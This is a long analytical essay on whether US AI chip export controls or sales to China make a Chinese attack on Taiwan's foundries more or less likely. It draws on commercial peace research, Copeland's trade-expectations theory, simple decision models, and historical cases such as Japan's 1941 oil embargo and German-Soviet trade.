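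China is also unlikely to slow its own chip industry just because it can buy American chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing's strategy as buying American chips while building up its own production. In Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* (January 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith quotes the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, who expects Chinese firms to train competing models on Nvidia's chips and then drop Nvidia once Huawei's are good enough. Smith adds that Americans who announce that they are selling chips to keep China dependent can hardly expect Beijing to cooperate.

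In response to the argument about Taiwan, Smith also contends that an American lead in AI makes war less likely. China can outproduce the United States in weapons, so he believes the main way it could lose is in a short, limited conflict that the United States won with better technology. Nobody knows exactly what AI would contribute, though he suggests coordinated drone swarms or large-scale hacking. He expects the possibility of such an advantage to make China's leaders more cautious. If the lead delays a war for five or ten years, China might by then have a less aggressive leader or an older population that is less willing to fight.

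The lead Smith wants to protect is large. He cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

Thompson would see the smaller ratio as safer because it lowers the denial value of an attack. Smith in effect replies that the American lead also increases the other losses from a war. In the earlier illustration, a China that the United States has cut off gains 90 points by attacking and loses 80. If the American lead added 10 points to China's losses, attacking would no longer bring China a net gain.

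Both effects could be real but may occur at different times. An American lead in AI makes war worse for China only once American forces can use it. Beijing could see the lead coming sooner, and would then have more reason to destroy the foundries while war was still no worse than before. Smith is therefore more convincing about an advantage the United States already has, and Thompson about one it is about to gain. Amodei's own account makes the period before the United States gains that advantage look more dangerous, because he compares a contest between a country that has such AI and one that doesn't to a war between humans and mice. A Chinese leader who believed this about the United States would have a strong reason to strike first.

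A narrower gap between the United States and China may not stay narrow. In a February 2025 interview, Amodei told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that he worried about the two countries being equally matched. If AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei expects, either side could go from near-equality to a large lead. Chip sales would then lower the denial value for a while and make it less certain who would pull ahead.

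The choice also depends on when a war is most likely. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, accept that controls can buy time, but share McKinney's worry that they weaken a deterrent that would otherwise last. They admit their conclusion assumes a risk of war that extends well beyond the next few years. Someone who thinks the immediate danger is much greater might prefer to keep the technological lead. Pham and Scholten would still restrict technology with direct military uses, but would give the restrictions expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They are most critical of controls that keep changing, because these encourage China to become self-sufficient without reliably holding it back.

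### When the defender needs the chips too

The United States also depends on Taiwan, and the AI boom has made it more dependent. In December 2025 Taiwan exported more to the United States than China did for the first time in many years, mostly because of demand for chips, according to Templeman's paper for Brookings (2026). Taiwan's government treats this dependence as an asset. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, called the island "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI (Voice of America, *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race*, 2026).

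Lyle Goldstein, an analyst of Chinese strategy, finds this kind of appeal alarming. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), he worries that TSMC's investment in the United States, which has grown to $265 billion, may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. He does not think guarding factories in Taiwan can justify a war with a highly motivated, nuclear-armed China. Goldstein fears the American intervention that Addison, the journalist who named the silicon shield, was counting on.

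Beijing might instead expect that a country which depends so heavily on the chips would make concessions to keep the supply going. Freymann (2026), in *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, imagines how China could test this. Dozens of Chinese coast guard vessels begin "routine customs inspections" of merchant ships near Taiwan's main ports, while Chinese officials demand manifests from incoming flights. Nearly all shipping companies and airlines comply because they fear losing their vessels, aircraft or insurance.

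In what strategists call a quarantine, China inspects shipments to and from Taiwan and chooses what gets through, whereas a full blockade would stop everything. In the scenario from an article quoted in Doomberg's *Flipping the Script*, China lets AI chips keep flowing to the United States, at least for a time. Washington must then decide whether to escalate, which might lose it the chips. If it accepts the inspections instead, Taiwan can no longer get the means to defend itself and will soon lose the leverage to resist.

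A quarantine of this kind gets around both versions of the silicon shield. China would not necessarily lose its own chip supply while the fabs keep working, so its dependence does little to deter it. American dependence becomes a reason not to resist, because the United States keeps its supply as long as it doesn't.

The decision rule shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that a war with the United States would cost China 100 points, and that its other costs, leaving out lost chips, come to 20. If Beijing thinks that the United States will fight with probability q, then C is 20 + 100q, and the earlier value of 70 corresponds to an even chance. For a China that depends on the foundries, an invasion pays when

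**75 > 30 + 20 + 100q**

which is true when q is below 0.25. In a quarantine that leaves chip exports alone, S, D and L all fall to zero. If China still expected the full political gain of 60, the quarantine would pay when

**60 > 20 + 100q**

or when q is below 0.4. China could therefore risk a quarantine while thinking American intervention too likely to risk an invasion. Expecting the full political gain is generous to the quarantine, since Taiwan might refuse to submit. If China expected less than 45 points from it, it would need to be more confident of American restraint than for an invasion. On the other hand, the United States may be less likely to fight over customs inspections than over a landing, and China's other costs would probably be lower too.

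China is already applying pressure short of war. A separate Brookings paper (2026) describes China's goal as persuading Taiwan's people that unification is inevitable, so that a future elected government agrees to political talks. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, argues that Beijing does not need to be certain the United States would abandon Taiwan, as long as it believes pressure can push Washington into bargaining, for instance by offering economic concessions in return for delay.

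Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* proposes that Washington openly adopt a policy of nonintervention, on the grounds that defending Taiwan is unnecessary for core American interests and would be extremely hard. One proposal is weak evidence of what a president would do, but Beijing can see that the idea has American supporters.

The main problem with yielding is that it would not secure the chips. Freymann's article points out that Washington could not trust Beijing to let exports continue forever. A government that badly needs the chips therefore has a reason to resist a quarantine early, before Taiwan is too weak to hold out. An invasion gives it even less reason to yield, because fighting on the island would probably stop the fabs whether or not American forces took part. So American dependence is more likely to strengthen deterrence against an invasion than against a quarantine in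 which the chips keep coming.

Fabs in Arizona would help the United States resist a quarantine, because it would have less to lose if exports from Taiwan stopped. But Pham and Scholten share Hsu's worry that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it had enough fabs of its own.

### Where the positions divide

Much of this disagreement depends on facts about trade, history and chipmaking. The broadest issue is whether trade restrains war at all. Pham and Scholten think ordinary trade does so only weakly, but that dependence on irreplaceable suppliers does so more effectively. A more direct test of Thompson's warning is how past states behaved when they relied on a rival for something vital, especially if they faced a cutoff and had to choose between giving way and attacking.

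Thompson's plan also requires China to remain dependent once it can buy the chips, while Alperovitch and Just Security expect it to end that dependence as soon as it can. Sacks and McCallion believe that captured fabs would not work. If they are wrong, the chance to capture working fabs gives China a motive to invade that neither takes seriously. The value to China of destroying or blockading the foundries depends on which side would lose more compute if Taiwan's output stopped, and on how long each could manage with the chips it already had.

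How much chips affect Beijing's thinking about Taiwan matters to all of these writers. If Beijing hardly cares about them, selling China chips will do little to keep the peace, as Sacks and McCallion's reasoning implies. But in that case cutting China off would not make war much more likely either, and Washington could decide what to sell mainly by how much the chips would strengthen its rival.

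## What research on trade and war shows

According to commercial peace theory, trade between states makes war between them less likely. Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that two nations that trade become dependent on each other, and the founders of European integration hoped that trade would prevent another world war. The claim that China's need for chips protects Taiwan is a narrow version of this theory.

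The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, note that trade grew quickly before the First World War while conflicts were frequent, and that both trade and conflict fell between the wars. After 1945 trade grew again and conflicts became rarer, but they did not clearly become rarer still when trade surged in the 1990s.

### Lost trade and costly signals

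The simplest reason to expect trade to prevent war is that war interrupts trade. Fighting closes borders and wrecks ports, so a country that buys a lot from its enemy loses a lot by attacking. This is the supply loss, L, from the earlier decision rule, extended from chips to everything the two countries trade.

Trade may also help governments judge each other's resolve. In a dispute, every government has a reason to say it would fight, even if it wouldn't, so a rival may mistake real resolve for a bluff and push too far. A government that cancels valuable contracts or bars an import it needs makes its threats more credible, because a bluffer would be reluctant to accept those losses. Countries that hardly trade with each other have fewer ways to show resolve without moving troops.

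Refusing to buy chips could serve as such a signal. If, during a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing refused chips that its AI companies badly wanted, Washington would have some reason to take Beijing's warnings more seriously. But Washington could not be sure of the motive, because Beijing might also refuse the chips to give Huawei and SMIC more customers. Under a complete American ban, China could not send this signal, because it would have no purchases to give up.

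### The bargaining objection

If both sides know how much harm a war would do, that harm may change what they demand from each other without making war less likely. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would do 20 points of damage to each. Each expects to net 30 points from a war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 30.

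Suppose that growing trade raises one country's cost of war to 40. It will then accept as little as 10, and if its rival knows this, the rival can demand up to 90 instead of 70. The two countries could already reach a deal before trade grew, so the extra trade gives the dependent country worse terms without making war less likely.

In Taiwan's case, the objection is that U, China's political gain from attacking now rather than waiting, might change with L. If Taipei knows that China needs its chips, it may feel free to move closer to formal independence. That would make waiting worse for Beijing and could weaken or cancel the deterrent.

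The objection is strongest when each government knows how much the other would lose from a war. In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2025) model a dispute in which each government knows its own loss but not the other's. Each announces its loss, and the one that announces the larger loss makes a concession to the other. Both therefore have a reason to understate their losses. If they understate them too much, the talks fail and war follows.

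Let a and b be the expected economic costs of war for the two countries, as percentages of their consumption, and let η measure how much private information they have. The chance P that the dispute ends peacefully and the average concession T from the first country to the second are

**P = ((a + b) / η)²**

**T = (a − b) / 2**

as long as a + b is smaller than η. Above that, the dispute always ends peacefully.

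Suppose a war would cost China 6 percent of its consumption and the United States 4 percent, and that η is 11. The chance of peace is then about 83 percent, and China makes a concession worth 1 percent of consumption on average. If a trade cutoff lowers China's cost of war to 5 percent, its average concession falls by half, but the chance of peace falls to 67 percent. China's dependence had both weakened its bargaining position and made war less likely.

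Mayer and colleagues fitted their model to trade between the United States and China from 1995 to 2020. They estimate that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth 0.2 percent of American consumption to keep the peace. As the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods, these concessions shrank, and by 2015 they had disappeared.

Their model also estimates how the extra risk of war from cutting trade changes the best American tariff on Chinese goods. That tariff would be 13 percent if the risk of war were ignored. Allowing for war lowers it to 8 percent if disputes are very likely to end peacefully. A tariff of 13 percent or more would make sense only if the chance of a peaceful outcome fell below 60 percent, because a country that expects to fight gains more from reducing its wartime losses in advance.

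These numbers are weak evidence about chips in particular. The model assumes that all other countries stay neutral, so it leaves out any American decision about whether to defend Taiwan. The reply to the bargaining objection still applies, though. Dependence can reduce the risk of war even when it leads the dependent country to make concessions, as long as each government remains unsure how much a war would hurt the other side.

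### Measuring dependence

Most statistical tests of commercial peace theory check whether pairs of countries that trade more have fewer armed clashes. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure dependence. *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) contrasts the work of John Oneal and Bruce Russett with that of Katherine Barbieri.

Oneal and Russett measured dependence by dividing the trade between two countries by the size of their economies. In several studies from 1997 onwards, they found that pairs with a higher ratio were less likely to come into military conflict. Barbieri instead divided the trade between two countries by each country's total trade, which shows how much a partner matters compared with other partners. The two measures can give very different results. If a country's foreign trade is 2 percent of its economy and half of that trade is with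 one neighbour, its dependence on that neighbour is 1 percent by Oneal and Russett's measure and 50 percent by Barbieri's.

Barbieri then combined the two countries' trade shares into three measures:

**salience = √(share₁ × share₂)**

**symmetry = 1 − |share₁ − share₂|**

**interdependence = salience × symmetry**

If each country does a tenth of its trade with the other, salience is 0.1, symmetry is 1 and interdependence is 0.1. If one country does half of its trade with the other, but the other does only 2 percent of its trade with the first, salience is still 0.1, while symmetry falls to 0.52 and interdependence to about 0.05. Barbieri found that symmetry was associated with less conflict, but that salience and interdependence were associated with more conflict in several versions of her analysis.

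Part of her result may come from geography. Martin and colleagues point out that she did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more and also have more to fight about, so trade can appear to cause conflict when the real cause is a shared border.

The effect of trade on conflict also seems to depend on the kind of country. Håvard Hegre and Michael Mousseau found that trade helped to prevent conflict when both countries were highly developed. Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco found that the effect reversed or became statistically insignificant when they accounted for democracy. Patrick McDonald linked peace to low trade barriers and a small state-owned sector. China is not a democracy and has a large state-owned sector, so an average that includes many rich democracies may exaggerate how much trade restrains it.

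A harder problem for all of these studies is that expected conflict can reduce trade. If companies pull out when they see a war coming, countries that are about to fight will trade little with each other, and it will look as though low trade caused the war.

Martin and colleagues checked whether trade fell before conflicts by comparing trade between hostile countries with the level expected from their size, distance and other features. When they used each country's trade with the United States as a benchmark, trade between future opponents was about 12 percent below the expected level three years before a conflict and 25 percent below it in the last year. The decline was no longer statistically significant when they used Switzerland as the benchmark. The fall in trade after a conflict began was much clearer and lasted for more than a decade. To reduce the influence of pre-conflict declines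 on their results, they related conflicts to trade four years earlier.

### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues argue that trade with a rival lowers the risk of war, because it gives a country something to lose, while trade with the rest of the world raises it. A country with many suppliers can more easily do without one of them, so it has less reason to make concessions in a dispute.

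They tested this on 223,788 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year between 1950 and 2000. In 1,223 of these, or about 0.55 percent, the two countries were in a military conflict. The definition of conflict includes displays of force such as mobilising troops, and only 11 percent of the conflicts were wars with at least 1,000 military deaths.

For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they estimated the average chance of conflict in 2000 and what it would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

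| Trade with each other | Trade with the rest of the world | Chance of conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

Growth in trade between neighbouring countries made conflict between them slightly less likely, but growth in their trade with other countries more than offset this. Overall, thirty years of globalisation raised their risk of conflict by about a fifth. The effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

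The evidence that trade with the rival prevents conflict is weaker than the evidence on trade with other countries. In the paper's preferred analysis, the effect of trade with the rival is significant only at the 10 percent level. It disappears when the paper compares each pair of countries with itself over time, whereas the effect of trade with others remains. The paper suggests that poor trade data for countries in conflict may be hiding the effect.

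Morelli and Sonno got clearer results by combining the two kinds of trade in one measure. They divided two countries' imports from each other by the two countries' total imports. A higher share went with less conflict, especially between countries that were close together. How hard the rival would be to replace therefore seems to matter more than how much the countries trade.

Martin and colleagues' theory supports Thompson and Pottinger on one point they share, that China should be kept from finding a substitute for foreign chips. If SMIC could make chips as good as TSMC's in large numbers, China would have the same kind of insurance that other suppliers provide in the theory.

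But chips don't fit the theory neatly, because it assumes that goods from different countries can partly replace each other. Martin and colleagues warn that the effect of trade with other countries might be reversed for intermediate goods, which companies use to make other products. For example, high-bandwidth memory from South Korea cannot replace an AI die from Taiwan, and a company that has bought a lot of this memory has more to lose if the dies stop coming.

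The theory also assumes that a war leaves trade with other countries mostly intact. In the data, imports from countries outside the conflict fell by at most about 5 percent. A war over Taiwan that drew in the United States would probably disrupt China's other trade far more, through sanctions and fighting at sea. China's trade with the rest of the world would then be another reason for China not to attack.

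### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that current trade is a poor guide to whether a country will fight. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he assumes that governments mainly want security, and that they need raw materials and markets to stay powerful. Dependence restrains a government that expects to keep its access to them, but gives a government that expects to lose access a reason to fight before it grows weaker.

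A small calculation shows how dependence can work in both directions. Let B be what a country gains if trade continues, A the harm it suffers if a supplier cuts it off, and p the chance that trade continues. The expected value of staying at peace is then

**pB − (1 − p)A**

Suppose A and B are both 30 for a highly dependent country. If it thinks trade has a 90 percent chance of continuing, peace is worth 24. If it thinks the chance is only 20 percent, peace is worth −18. For a country that depends only slightly on trade, with A and B both at 5, peace is worth 4 at the higher probability and −3 at the lower one. If war is worth −10 to either country, only the highly dependent country attacks, and only when it thinks the chance of trade continuing is 20 percent.

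A supplier may cut trade for many reasons. Morelli and Sonno list six that Copeland considers. Three involve other countries: the buyer's relations with other great powers, instability in a small state that both sides need, and actions by a third power that force the supplier to intervene. The other three are the supplier's fear of the buyer's economic growth, the exhaustion of its own raw materials, and its legislature's opposition to the government's trade policy.

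At least two of these apply to chips. American export controls are partly a response to China's growing power. The House of Representatives has already passed the Remote Access Security Act, so even a friendly president cannot promise China lasting access.

Each side's precautions can also raise tensions. If a buyer prepares for a cutoff by building up its army or finding other sources, the supplier may see this as a threat and restrict trade further. In a roundtable on the book, McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) call this a "trade-security spiral".

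Copeland tested his theory on 40 crises and wars among great powers between 1790 and 1991. About a quarter had almost nothing to do with trade. He found that his theory fitted 86.7 percent of the remaining 30, which would be 26 cases. According to Morelli and Sonno, he found that the realist view, in which dependence simply makes countries insecure, fitted about a third of the 30, and the liberal view, in which trade prevents war, fitted a tenth.

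Those scores are less impressive than they look, because Copeland studied only periods that ended in a crisis or war, so his list omits any conflict that trade prevented. In the roundtable, Benjamin Fordham gives the example of Britain and the United States, whose relations stayed peaceful after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border. He also questions how Copeland counted cases, since the Cold War supplied 11 of the 40 and the Napoleonic Wars only one. Counting differently would have produced a different percentage.

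Fordham also doubts that Copeland's theory is a real alternative to commercial peace theory. If war cuts off a country's trade, the country loses the trade it would have had in the future, and current trade was always just an easy way to estimate that loss. On this reading, Copeland's main contribution is to show that a large trade flow does little to prevent war if the buyer thinks the trade is about to end.

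The theory predicts that tighter chip controls will make China more willing to risk war, and that the danger will be greatest while China still badly needs foreign chips but no longer expects to get them. Once Chinese factories can replace those chips, a cutoff would do much less harm, and China would have less reason to fight over one.

McKinney argues that controls leave China with less to lose, which affects only L. Under Copeland's theory, controls could also raise U, because a country that expects to become weaker gains more by acting now than by waiting.

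However, a country that fears a cutoff has reason to attack only if it expects war to improve its position. Japan went to war in 1941, under an American embargo, hoping to seize oil. An attack that stopped Taiwan's fabs, by contrast, would end China's supply from them. It would make sense as a response to a cutoff only if Beijing expected to get the fabs working again or to gain from its rivals' loss. If it expected neither, fear of losing access would give China little reason to attack the fabs but a strong reason to build its own.

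The Soviet case also shows that denying a rival advanced technology need not lead to war. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy refused to let the Soviet Union buy higher-technology goods, according to an Air University review of a later book by Copeland. In Copeland's account, the Cold War wound down only when both sides signalled that they would commit to more trade. The two superpowers never fought each other directly. However, the Soviet Union never relied on American technology as heavily as Chinese AI companies rely on TSMC, and nuclear weapons gave both sides another reason for caution.

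It is also hard to know what China expects. Pham and Scholten note that Washington lifted restrictions on exports of chip design software in July 2025 and later cleared H200 sales to around ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. Patrick Shea, another reviewer in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, is concerned that Copeland doesn't settle how far ahead governments look. This matters a lot for chips, because Beijing might expect to buy some this year, fear tighter controls next year and hope not to need to buy any in ten years.

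### When the whole world uses a strategic place

Taiwan's foundries matter to many countries besides China and the United States. In *Globalization mitigates the risk of conflict caused by strategic territory*, Gallea and Rohner (2021) examined whether other places that matter to world trade become safer as trade grows. They studied maritime chokepoints, such as straits and capes, where ships must use narrow passages.

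The study divided the world's land into 64,818 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and recorded whether each had any violent conflict in each year from 1989 to 2018. On average, a square had a 1.5 percent chance of conflict in a given year. The study then compared places in the same country at different distances from a chokepoint, in years when world trade was high or low relative to the world economy.

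When trade equalled 40 percent of world output, being 1,100 kilometres closer to a chokepoint raised the chance of conflict by about 0.4 percentage points, a quarter of the average risk. At 60 percent, the same difference in distance lowered the chance by about 0.2 points. The effect reversed at roughly 53 percent.

Gallea and Rohner explain this with a model in which valuable territory tempts people to fight over it, but growing trade gives major powers more reason to step in and keep the routes open. They also found that defence cooperation agreements helped protect places near chokepoints, though somewhat less than trade did.

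The study suggests that outsiders will sometimes protect a place they depend on. This makes it better evidence that the silicon shield could work through American intervention than through China's own need for the chips. But most of the conflicts in the data took place within countries, where a major power could often intervene without fighting another one. Intervening around Taiwan would be far more dangerous because the possible attacker is itself a major power.

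### Inputs that an invader cannot capture

According to Demir (2023), in *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, most research on trade and war uses total exports and imports of finished goods. Those totals show what countries rely on each other to consume, but they leave out the intermediate goods countries need from each other for production. Losing one hard-to-replace part can stop an entire industry.

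Pham and Scholten base their theory on this difference. They think ordinary trade is a weak deterrent because a country can often find another partner or conquer what it needs. Russia redirected its energy exports after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and they consider the disruption manageable. An invader can also seize an oil field or farmland and use it afterwards.

A global value chain, in which companies in several countries each do part of the production, is harder to conquer because an invader who seizes one stage still lacks the others if the foreign suppliers stop cooperating. Pham and Scholten therefore expect trade to deter war most when production depends on inputs that only suppliers outside the conquered territory can provide. In their example, a country that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics is much safer than one that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel.

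They think this makes "silicon shield" the wrong name, because a TSMC that needed only Taiwanese inputs would be well worth seizing. They call the whole supplier network a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), an article in the *Review of International Political Economy*, tests the broader theory by examining whether international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers code each case for several conditions and for the outcome, then look for combinations of conditions that regularly appear with that outcome.

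They concluded from this comparison with ordinary trade that value chains promote peace on the whole, and that reshoring, or bringing production back home, can unintentionally make peace less secure. A separate case study applies the theory to semiconductors and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

The design suits a theory in which trade matters only in combination with other factors, such as whether an invader can use what it captures. It also avoids averaging steel and lithography optics together. Because it includes crises that did not escalate, it partly avoids the problem with Copeland's list.

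This analysis has a similar problem, though, because it includes only disputes that had already become crises. It therefore cannot show whether value chains stop disputes from getting that far. Complex value chains are also fairly recent, which limits what older crises can show about them. Countries that share such chains tend to be rich and friendly with each other, and both conditions favor peace on their own. Finally, qualitative comparative analysis finds patterns but does not estimate how much a condition changes the chance of war, so it cannot show how much danger a particular export control adds.

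The semiconductor case illustrates the theory but does little to confirm it, because China also did not invade Taiwan before the island became important to chipmaking.

Export controls also complicate the theory. Pham and Scholten write that the testudo still works as long as China needs ASML's machines and American design software. But ASML already cannot sell China its EUV machines, so China would not lose access to new ones by attacking. Its inability to get them makes captured foundries less useful, which lowers capture value, S. China's dependence also raises the supply loss, L, only if China is getting something from foreign suppliers in peacetime, such as older machines, spare parts, software or finished chips.

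Inputs that are hard to replace also give their suppliers more power. When a state uses its control over an economic hub to spy on others or cut them off, scholars call it "weaponized interdependence." Demir describes how Japan tightened the rules on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over compensation for the Second World War. Nearly 90 percent of South Korea's photoresist, the light-sensitive material used to print chip patterns, came from Japan, and South Korean firms had to accept the restrictions.

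Pham and Scholten's theory and Copeland's therefore apply most strongly to the same goods, which are inputs the buyer cannot replace. Such a buyer has a lot to lose from war but also good reason to fear being cut off in peacetime. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the buyer trusts the supplier to keep selling, and American chip policy has given China little reason for that trust.

Pham and Scholten prefer what they call friendshoring to a fully American supply chain. They think TSMC's fabs in Arizona can protect the United States against a disruption while leaving it dependent on allies for machines and materials. They expect value chains to work best as a deterrent to full-scale war. To deter a blockade or lesser pressure, they say, governments would also have to make clear what would trigger retaliation. They do not claim that keeping the chains intact would guarantee peace.

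### Applying the averages to China and Taiwan

The statistical studies cannot directly measure the deterrent value of AI chips, because they measure trade by its total value, so chips count the same as furniture of equal value. Martin and colleagues estimate that the growth in trade between nearby countries from 1970 to 2000, which was 154 percent for the typical pair, lowered their chance of conflict from 4.81 to 4.46 percent. By the same estimates, losing a product that made up a twentieth of a pair's trade would raise the chance of conflict by only about 0.02 percentage points.

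An average can also hide large differences between cases. A fall of 0.35 percentage points means about three or four fewer conflicts for every thousand pairs of countries in a year. Trade may have made every pair slightly more cautious, or it may have prevented conflict between a few pairs and had no effect on the rest. Whether China and Taiwan resemble those few cannot be determined from the data.

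Averages are more useful for judging how confident to be at the start that trade prevents war. Countries that trade heavily still fight, and the measured benefit is small and not very robust, so it is hard to believe that trade alone prevents war. But the averages don't justify dismissing trade either. Someone who thinks chips will restrain China much more than ordinary trade restrains other countries needs evidence about the chips themselves, including how easily China could replace them and whether it expects to keep getting them.

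Testing Copeland's theory requires evidence beyond trade statistics, which do not record what leaders expect. Two countries can trade the same amount even if one government plans for decades of commerce and the other stockpiles for an embargo. Historians can sometimes identify these expectations from records of what leaders discussed before deciding whether to fight.

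## Dependent states that attacked their suppliers

Japan in 1941, Germany in 1941 and Russia in 2014 each used force while relying on foreign suppliers for goods their militaries badly needed. Japan's supplier had already stopped selling, Germany's was delivering on time, and Russia's stopped because of the attack. The three governments also differed in how much they could hope to capture.

### Japan's oil in 1941

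Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937, and its ships and aircraft ran mostly on imported oil. Financial History (2020) estimates that the United States supplied 80 percent of Japan's oil in about 1937. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) puts the American share at 50 percent for the 1930s, with another 25 percent from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The 50 percent figure covers only crude oil, which may explain part of the gap. Japan tried to make liquid fuel from coal, without success.

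American officials knew how much the oil mattered to Japan, but the United States kept selling it for a time. According to a State Department account published by the Office of the Historian, officials expected an embargo to lead Japan to attack British and Dutch possessions in Asia rather than the United States, which might then draw the United States into a war before it had rearmed. They also didn't want to give Japan an excuse to take the Dutch East Indies while Germany occupied the Netherlands. Thompson similarly argues for selling chips to China because he thinks a rival that can buy what it needs has less reason to attack someone else's territory.

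Japan was still negotiating with the Dutch East Indies in May 1941, according to the chronology *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*. But in July it moved troops into southern Indochina, a French colony from which it could attack the islands. General Hajime Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, had recommended the move even though he predicted it would "certainly provoke Great Britain and the United States", according to Defense Media Network.

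On 25 July the United States froze Japan's assets. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* says Dean Acheson, a State Department official, started what became a trade embargo. President Roosevelt let it stand, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser. JACAR, an official Japanese archive, describes the measure as an outright ban on oil exports. After the cutoff, the Japanese army increasingly feared that the country would run out of resources, and in September the war minister told students to economise.

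According to The National Interest's *To Get Oil for Its Empire* (2021), Japan's leaders had to choose between giving up their conquests and finding more oil. Military planners thought they had to capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies by the end of 1941. They expected the United States to oppose this, so they decided to cripple its Pacific fleet first. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

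Historians disagree about whether the embargo caused the war or only brought it forward. Edward Miller, who wrote a history of the American financial measures, argues that the freeze did more than anything else to push Japan towards Pearl Harbor. In his account, Roosevelt wanted to make Japan change course, but his officials went further and stopped the country from buying anything it needed to survive economically. Others see the war mainly as a struggle over Southeast Asia's oil, rubber and tin that had begun well before the freeze.

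There is some evidence that Japan would have moved south sooner or later. *Financial History* says Japan had long contemplated invading southern Indochina and that its admirals already coveted the region's oil in 1937. In April 1941 the foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, met Hitler in Berlin. According to German records in *Analytical List of Documents*, Matsuoka said that Japan would have to fight some day if it stayed on its present course, and that it should risk war with America at the right moment. But he admitted that he didn't dare mention his plans in Japan, where many people thought him dangerous, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the government intended.

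The two explanations are partly compatible. Japan occupied southern Indochina while it could still buy American oil, so its dependence did not prevent a move that one of its top generals expected to be provocative. It attacked the Dutch East Indies only after the oil stopped. A government can want an oil field for years but put off seizing it as long as it can buy oil. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the embargo left Japan with much less supply to lose (L) and made waiting more damaging each month as its stocks ran down, which raised the gain from attacking at once (U). The oil fields also had a high capture value (S).

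Japan took the islands between January and March 1942. A wartime estimate on History Commons held that Japan needed their crude to yield about 28 million barrels of "black oil" and 2 to 3 million barrels of aviation fuel a year. It estimated that Japan got only 11 million barrels of crude in 1942 but would have about 55 million available in 1943. Another wartime assessment, *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, also assumed that Japan could get plenty of crude, and identified its refineries as the weak point.

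In the end Japan could not bring enough of the oil home. According to Financial History, tankers were carrying about 1.75 million barrels a month to the home islands in August 1943. That autumn American submarines shifted their attacks to the oil routes. By October 1944 shipments had fallen to 300,000 barrels a month, and by April 1945 Japan's merchant fleet could no longer supply the home islands.

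### German-Soviet trade before the invasion

Germany's war with Britain cut it off from most overseas suppliers. Germany needed oil, grain, rubber, and manganese for making steel. Under agreements that began in August 1939, the Soviet Union supplied raw materials in exchange for German machinery and weapons.

In *Feeding the German Eagle*, reviewed by Heaney (2001), the historian Edward Ericson calculates that without Soviet deliveries Germany would have run out of oil, manganese and grain by the late summer of 1941, and out of rubber half a year earlier. Germany had no alternative trading partner, although the Soviet Union had others. A Czech study, *Hospodářská spolupráce totalitních režimů na příkladu Německa a Sovětského svazu* (2014), is a little more cautious, concluding that the trade solved part of Germany's import problem, mainly in the first months of the war.

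Soviet deliveries depended on politics. Karl Schnurre, Germany's chief trade negotiator, reported that they fell to 17 million Reichsmarks in January 1941 and 11 million in February, probably in part because relations had cooled. They jumped in March, and in April alone Germany received 208,000 tons of grain, 90,000 tons of petroleum, and about 4,000 tons of rubber shipped from East Asia on Soviet railways.

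In mid-May Schnurre reported that the Soviets were delivering on time despite the burden, and he thought Germany could ask for even more. *Analytical List of Documents* includes his memorandum and the record that the German ambassador, Count von der Schulenburg, made of a talk with Hitler on 28 April. Schulenburg told Hitler that Moscow might supply up to 5 million tons of grain the following year, and Hitler replied that he thought transport would limit the deliveries. Germany was the partner falling behind, and it could not meet its later delivery dates, especially for arms, though the Soviets would feel this only after 1 August.

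So Germany had no supply cutoff to respond to. On the day of Schulenburg's talk with Hitler, Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official in the Foreign Office, warned that Germany would defeat Russia militarily but lose economically. He doubted that Germany could make much use of what it conquered, because he expected the population to resist passively.

Hitler expected to take by force what Germany was already buying from the Soviet Union. Two days before the invasion, General Georg Thomas, who ran the military's war economy office, wrote that Hitler had decided Germany could not make everything it lacked, and that "what one does not have, but needs, one must conquer" (Thomas, *Memorandum on Hitler's "new conception"*, 1941). Senior officials had already discussed how to feed the army from Soviet territory and concluded that many millions of people would starve as a result (Nuremberg Trials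 Project, *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union*, 1941).

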